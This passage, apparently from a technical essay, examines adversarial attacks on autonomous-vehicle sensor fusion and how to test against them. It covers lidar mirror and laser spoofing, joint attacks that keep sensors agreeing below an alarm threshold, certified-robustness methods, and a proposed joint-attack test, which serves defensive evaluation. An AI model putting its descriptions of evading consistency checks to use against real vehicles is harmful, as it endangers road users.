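| Attacker's knowledge and effort | Not specified | Full knowledge of both channels and the fusion step, with a stated amount of computing and number of trials |
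| Guarantee in ordinary driving | At most one obstacle in a million missed | The same |
| Guarantee under attack | None | The car detects the object too late to stop in at most 5% of complete approaches |
| Evidence | Separate tests of each channel, with the miss rates multiplied | Joint test drives or a justified limit on correlation, plus joint attacks on the combined output |
| Attacks not covered | Not specified | Lasers, projected images and tampering with the car's data, each assigned to a named team |

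The ideal guarantee would be that no input lies in both the feasible set and the joint failure region. This involves no probabilities, so it needs no assumption of independence. Testing could refute it with a single successful object but could not prove it, however many attacks failed. A proof might be possible for simple detectors. The safety layer in *Synergistic Simplex* relies on a lidar method that is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This detection guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and a contract that covers attacks would have to specify whether those conditions include surfaces that deflect laser pulses.

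For neural networks, a measured success rate is more realistic. If testers make 59 separate approaches with different altered objects and the car detects every one in time, they can be 95% confident that attacks of this kind succeed less than 5% of the time. A better search might still find an object that the car fails to detect in time on every approach. The contract must therefore include the attacker's knowledge and effort, so that readers can judge whether the test was strong enough.

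The choice of feasible set matters just as much. A manufacturer could allow only stickers, which barely affect a lidar, and report an excellent result. The set should be based on what an attacker with the stated means can do on a road, and someone other than the perception team should choose it.

### The joint failure that nobody tests

Suppose a manufacturer's safety team follows ISO 21448 and leaves out deliberate attacks. It reports that the camera and lidar miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. The security team follows ISO/SAE 21434 and lists an attack on the camera and an attack on the lidar as separate threats. It rates the damage from each as low because the other sensor would still detect the obstacle, and cites the safety team's report as evidence.

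Neither team has tested an object that misleads both sensors, although each has followed its standard and the safety team's figure may be correct for ordinary driving. The safety team treats such an object as an attack, which is outside its scope, while the security team relies on redundancy that nobody has tested under attack. If the manufacturer has also split a level D requirement between two level B channels, it has used the same untested independence to justify developing each channel less rigorously.

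Closing this gap requires someone responsible for ensuring that the contract's guarantee holds under attack, with access to both channels and permission to attack their combined output. More test driving or more attacks on single sensors wouldn't close it. ISO 26262 already requires companies to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity staff, but the two teams can exchange reports without ever running a joint attack.

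The safety team should also see the results of such attacks, because an object an attacker makes on purpose may resemble one that occurs by accident. In tests by Cao and colleagues, both networks sometimes missed the same randomly dented cone, so a safety team could look for damaged cones in its own recordings and measure how often both channels miss them.

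## What different sensors still add against an attacker

A second kind of sensor can make an attack much harder, but a manufacturer can't calculate how much harder by multiplying ordinary miss rates. Each sensor that the attacker's tools can't affect leaves fewer feasible inputs that defeat every sensor at once. Radar had this effect against the rooftop object in the tests by Zhu, Miao and colleagues.

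Attacks that mislead every sensor also take more knowledge and preparation, as the altered traffic cone did. An attack that misleads only one sensor is easier, but it makes that sensor's data contradict the others', which the car can detect if its software compares them.

### A false position exposed by inertial sensors

Localization provides a controlled test of this benefit. Many systems work out the car's position by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones, a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) attacked SLAM with a roadside laser that adds a false, moving wall to the point cloud. The software treats the wall as part of the street and miscalculates how the car has moved. The attack worked even in places with many distinctive features, where earlier attacks had often failed. According to an analysis they cite,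 an error of 0.29 metres may be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

The laser has no effect on inertial sensors, which measure the car's rotation and acceleration, or on sensors that count wheel turns. The researchers' defence, ISD-SLAM, estimates the car's movement from these sensors alone and compares the result with the lidar's estimate:

D = w₁ × (difference in direction) + w₂ × (difference in speed),

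where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. When D exceeds a threshold, the car discards the lidar position and relies on the inertial estimate. After the attack, it restarts the lidar localization from the position it has reached. Nagata and colleagues report that ISD-SLAM detected the false positions with over 90% accuracy and limited the resulting drift.

The attack also misled FAST-LIO2, which merges lidar and inertial data into one estimate. The inertial data exposed the attack only when the software kept them separate from the lidar data and compared the two results.

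This success doesn't carry over directly to obstacle detection, because an inertial sensor can't detect a pedestrian. Inertial estimates also become less accurate with time, so they can replace the lidar only briefly. An attacker who knows the threshold can shift the estimated position slowly enough to stay below it. If the check tolerates a sideways error of 0.1 metres per second, the car can be 0.29 metres off after about three seconds.

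### A radar with little influence

Detectors that combine camera and radar can have the same weakness as FAST-LIO2. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered one sensor's data at a time in nuScenes recordings. The table shows how much the mean average precision of two object detectors fell relative to their scores on unaltered data.

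| Change to the data | CRN | RADIANT |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera image strongly blurred | 25% | 25% |
| 70% of radar points removed | 3% | 3% |
| False radar points added (50% of the original number) | 7% | 2% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 8% | 4% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the detectors as comparatively robust to radar attacks. But a detector that performs almost as well after losing most of its radar points can't be gaining much from them, so the radar is also unlikely to correct an error in the camera image.

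The 25% probably understates the damage, because the researchers blurred only the front camera, one of six in nuScenes. They left the radar data intact. Several kinds of strong blur lowered each detector's score to almost the same level, as one would expect if the detector had lost nearly everything in front of the car but still worked in the other directions.

The tests used blurs and random errors, not optimized attacks, and didn't target both sensors at once. The results indicate which sensor the detectors depend on, but not how hard a joint attack would be.

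### Checks between sensors and over time

A consistency check looks for combinations of data that a real scene would rarely produce. The simplest kind compares sensors. If the lidar detects a car but the camera image shows none in the same place, the system raises an alarm. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) applies this idea to an attack in which a roadside mirror redirects the lidar's pulses and makes a phantom object appear behind the mirror. It adds a thermal camera to the test vehicle, because a phantom car has no warm engine.

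An ordinary camera may be less useful here, since a mirror also reflects visible light and might show the camera a car in the same place. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) point out in *MirrorGuard* that thermal cameras have problems too, such as with rain, dirt on the lens, and small or distant mirrors.

Other checks compare successive moments, and *ADoPT* (2023) describes several. 3D-TC2 predicts where each object will move and compares that with the next detections. PercepGuard checks whether an object's motion fits its label, so a "pedestrian" travelling at 60 km/h would raise an alarm. ADoPT itself checks the lidar points for inconsistencies, so it doesn't depend on the type of object.

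Such checks work best against an object that flickers or jumps. In the benchmark *ATLAS* (2026), a phantom car stays in view for 32 frames, or about 3.2 seconds, which matches what existing laser equipment can sustain. A car at 50 km/h travels about 44 metres in that time, so it can't wait for the phantom to disappear. A physical object is even harder to catch this way because it stays in one place. If both channels miss it throughout the approach, there is no disagreement between sensors or sudden change to detect.

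A check can also test whether one sensor's data are physically possible. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses to make false echoes easier to reject. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that attacks can still succeed more than 35% of the time against industry-grade detectors with this protection. Varying the timing doesn't protect against mirrors at all, because the echoes come from the lidar's own pulses. To detect mirrors, MirrorGuard looks for large flat surfaces and for points that seem to lie behind them. A mirror is opaque, so the lidar can't have measured those points directly, and two reflections also make them unusually dim.

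MirrorGuard needs only lidar data to identify the phantom obstacle in a mirror attack. In nine recordings of real attacks, it removed 96.31% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the 22.9 million other points. In simulated drives without MirrorGuard, the car stopped for the phantom and a following car hit it from behind. With MirrorGuard, neither the stop nor the collision happened in any drive with the original attack. Better use of lidar data can therefore provide part of the protection that people expect from a second sensor.

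Bouferroum and colleagues also state which attacks the filter covers. For example, the mirror must be large enough to appear flat, and the phantom must stay in view over several scans. Stating these limits is good practice, but it also helps an attacker find attacks the filter doesn't cover. Because the filter deletes points, it also has to be tested for whether it causes the system to miss real objects. A pedestrian behind a pane of glass would be a good test case, because glass can reflect like a mirror without being opaque.

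### The cost of false alarms

Sensors often disagree without an attack, for example when a lidar detects a dark obstacle at night that the camera can't. *Seeing is Deceiving* warns that a simple comparison of camera and lidar could cause dangerous false alarms. Checks for lidar shadows have a similar problem, since noise or sensor limitations can leave an empty area in the point cloud.

Suppose a car compares its sensors' readings of 1,000 objects an hour and, on average, raises a false alarm for one of them. If attacks occur once in a million hours, there are about a million false alarms for every attack. The car can't brake hard at every alarm, so it needs a milder response, such as slowing slightly while it collects more data.

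Requiring the disagreement to last for five frames would prevent many of these alarms. At ten frames a second, this delays the response by half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres. A higher alarm threshold also reduces false alarms, but it lets an attacker cause more disagreement without triggering an alarm.

Research on attacks rarely examines these trade-offs. Khan and colleagues list the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as one of the main gaps in the studies they reviewed.

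### When the attacker knows the check

An attacker who knows about a check can include it in a joint attack. Let s_i(x′) again be the margin of channel i, which is negative once the channel is dangerously wrong. Let D(x′) be the amount of disagreement the check measures, and τ the level at which it raises an alarm. The attacker then searches the feasible set for an input that minimises

Σ_i max(0, s_i(x′)) + μ × max(0, D(x′) − τ),

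where μ sets how much weight the check receives. The last term is zero when the check stays silent, so the attacker doesn't need perfect agreement between the sensors, only enough to avoid an alarm. This is how feature squeezing failed against adaptive attacks. The coordinated phantoms that Khan and Hasan simulated follow the same principle by giving the camera and lidar matching false evidence.

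The check can still help, because the attacker has to satisfy one more condition. How much it helps depends on whether the attacker can influence what the check measures. A lidar shadow, for example, is hard to remove. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019), a study of motion and magnetic sensors in phones, states that such comparisons can protect only as long as the attacker doesn't control all the sensors.

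### Guarantees for camera and lidar together

Tests can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. Certified robustness guarantees that no change within a stated limit can alter a system's result, whatever method the attacker uses. Two methods from 2024 extend this guarantee to systems with several kinds of input.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker can change only a limited number of elements in each input. In one task, a network marks the road in a camera image using a depth image, which stores a distance for each pixel. MMCert keeps a small random sample of pixels from both images, runs the network on the sample, and repeats this 100 times. Each pixel then gets the label it received most often.

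The attacker can influence only those votes whose sample contains a changed pixel. Let q be the probability that a sample contains none, and let p_A and p_B be the shares of votes for the winning label and the runner-up. Each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two votes, so, apart from a small rounding term, the result is safe if

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q).

Even a unanimous vote is therefore safe only if q is at least one half. Each image has 465,750 pixels, and MMCert samples 9,000 from the camera image and 1,000 from the depth image. With these settings, q falls below one half once the attacker changes about 32 pixels in each image. The practical limit is lower because 100 samples can't prove that a vote would always be unanimous. An altered traffic cone a few metres ahead would change more than a thousand pixels.

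MMCert was also tested on recognising emotions from video and sound. With eight of 108 video frames and eight of 79,380 audio frames changed, it guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of test samples, compared with none for an older method. With ten of each changed, MMCert could not guarantee a correct answer for any sample.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers changes more like those that happen on a road. The car in front may turn by up to a certain angle or be at any distance within a certain range, which changes both the camera image and the point cloud. COMMIT adds random noise to both inputs many times and uses the median result. It repeats this at closely spaced angles or distances, then calculates how much the result could differ between them.

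For the detector's confidence, the median at every allowed position is at least as high as the lowest score found at the tested positions, if one takes a lower percentile there instead of the median. That percentile is

Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, M_x and M_p are the largest changes in the image and point cloud between any allowed position and the nearest tested one, and σ_x and σ_p are the noise levels. If the two ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, the square root is 0.5 and the percentile is about 31. If the 31st-percentile score is above 0.8 at every tested position, the median stays above 0.8 everywhere in the range.

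The table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes for which COMMIT could guarantee detection with confidence above 0.8, or a box that overlaps the car's true position well enough. Two of the detectors use a single sensor and two combine camera and lidar.

| Detector | Detected, turned up to 30° either way | Located, turned up to 30° either way | Detected, 10–15 m ahead | Located, 10–15 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
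| MonoCon (camera) | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND (lidar) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs (both) | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that fusion models are more robust than single-sensor models. A fusion model has the best result in each column, but adding a sensor doesn't guarantee an improvement. The camera detector beats CLOCs at detecting turned cars and FocalsConv at detecting cars at different distances. The lidar detector's detection scores of zero depend partly on the confidence threshold. When the researchers searched for the worst angle, its boxes still overlapped the turned car well enough in 55% of scenes, but its confidence was too low for them to count as detections.

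COMMIT's guarantees hold with 95% confidence and rest on an assumption about how smoothly the sensor data change between tested positions, which COMMIT checked by experiment but did not prove. They cover only an ordinary car that turns or moves, not one with a different shape or colour. Extending the method to altered shapes would take a huge amount of computation. COMMIT divides the range of angles into 600 steps. At that resolution, a shape described by only ten numbers would have about 6 × 10²⁷ combinations to check, and a realistic object needs far more numbers.

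*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) provides a different kind of guarantee by calculating formal bounds on a camera's position and orientation from a single image of a target with known geometry. A car could perhaps use these bounds to check its lidar localization, but the guarantee applies only to one camera.

### A joint-attack test

Since current guarantees don't cover altered objects, a claim of protection has to rest on attacks that testers carry out. A suitable test would have five steps:

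1. Define the feasible set, the attacker's knowledge and what counts as a success before testing starts.
2. Measure how often the system misses ordinary objects and randomly altered ones.
3. Attack each channel alone, with full knowledge of it.
4. Attack all the channels, the fusion step and any consistency checks together, with the same knowledge and effort.
5. Repeat the attacks after every update to the networks, sensors or fusion software.

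In an invented example, the feasible set contains roadside objects with altered shapes and colours. The car has a camera channel and a lidar channel. It stops if either channel detects an obstacle and slows down if it finds an unexplained lidar shadow. Testers spend 1, 10 or 100 days of computing on each object. An attack succeeds if the car doesn't stop in time during a complete approach. When testers test a single channel, the car relies on that channel alone. Randomly altered objects succeed against the complete system on 1% of approaches.

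| Target of the attack | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera channel alone | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Lidar channel alone | 15% | 40% | 80% |
| Product of the two rates | 6% | 28% | 72% |
| Both channels, without the shadow check | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| Complete system | 2% | 12% | 40% |

The complete system should be compared with the lidar alone, since the lidar is the better single channel. Adding the camera lowers the success rate of a 100-day attack only from 80% to 70%, and adding the shadow check lowers it further, to 40%. To succeed 40% of the time, an attacker needs 10 days of computing against the lidar alone and 100 days against the complete system, so the camera and shadow check together make the attack take ten times as much computing. The manufacturer can claim this increase, but it can't claim that the car is safe from an attacker with 100 days of computing.

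If the joint success rate were clearly higher than the lidar's own, the test of the lidar would be too weak, because its search must have missed objects that the joint search found. With 100 approaches for each entry in the table, each using a different object, a measured success rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 50%. Testers can run most of the search in simulation, but they have to build some of the objects and drive past them to check whether the simulated rates hold on a road.

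The manufacturer should report false alarms from the same version of the system. Suppose the shadow check slows the car on 20 of 10,000 ordinary approaches. If the car passes 50 roadside objects an hour, it will slow down needlessly about once every ten hours. Raising the alarm threshold would make this rarer, but the 40% figure would no longer apply, and the testers would have to attack the system again.

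Suppose the manufacturer retrains the lidar network. The testers try the 40 objects that defeated the old version after 100 days of computing, and only 4 of them defeat the new one. They then spend 100 days of computing on each of 100 new objects designed against the new version, and 38 succeed. The update stops most of the old attacks but makes new ones no harder to find. If the testers reused only the old objects, the manufacturer could report a 90% reduction in successful attacks.
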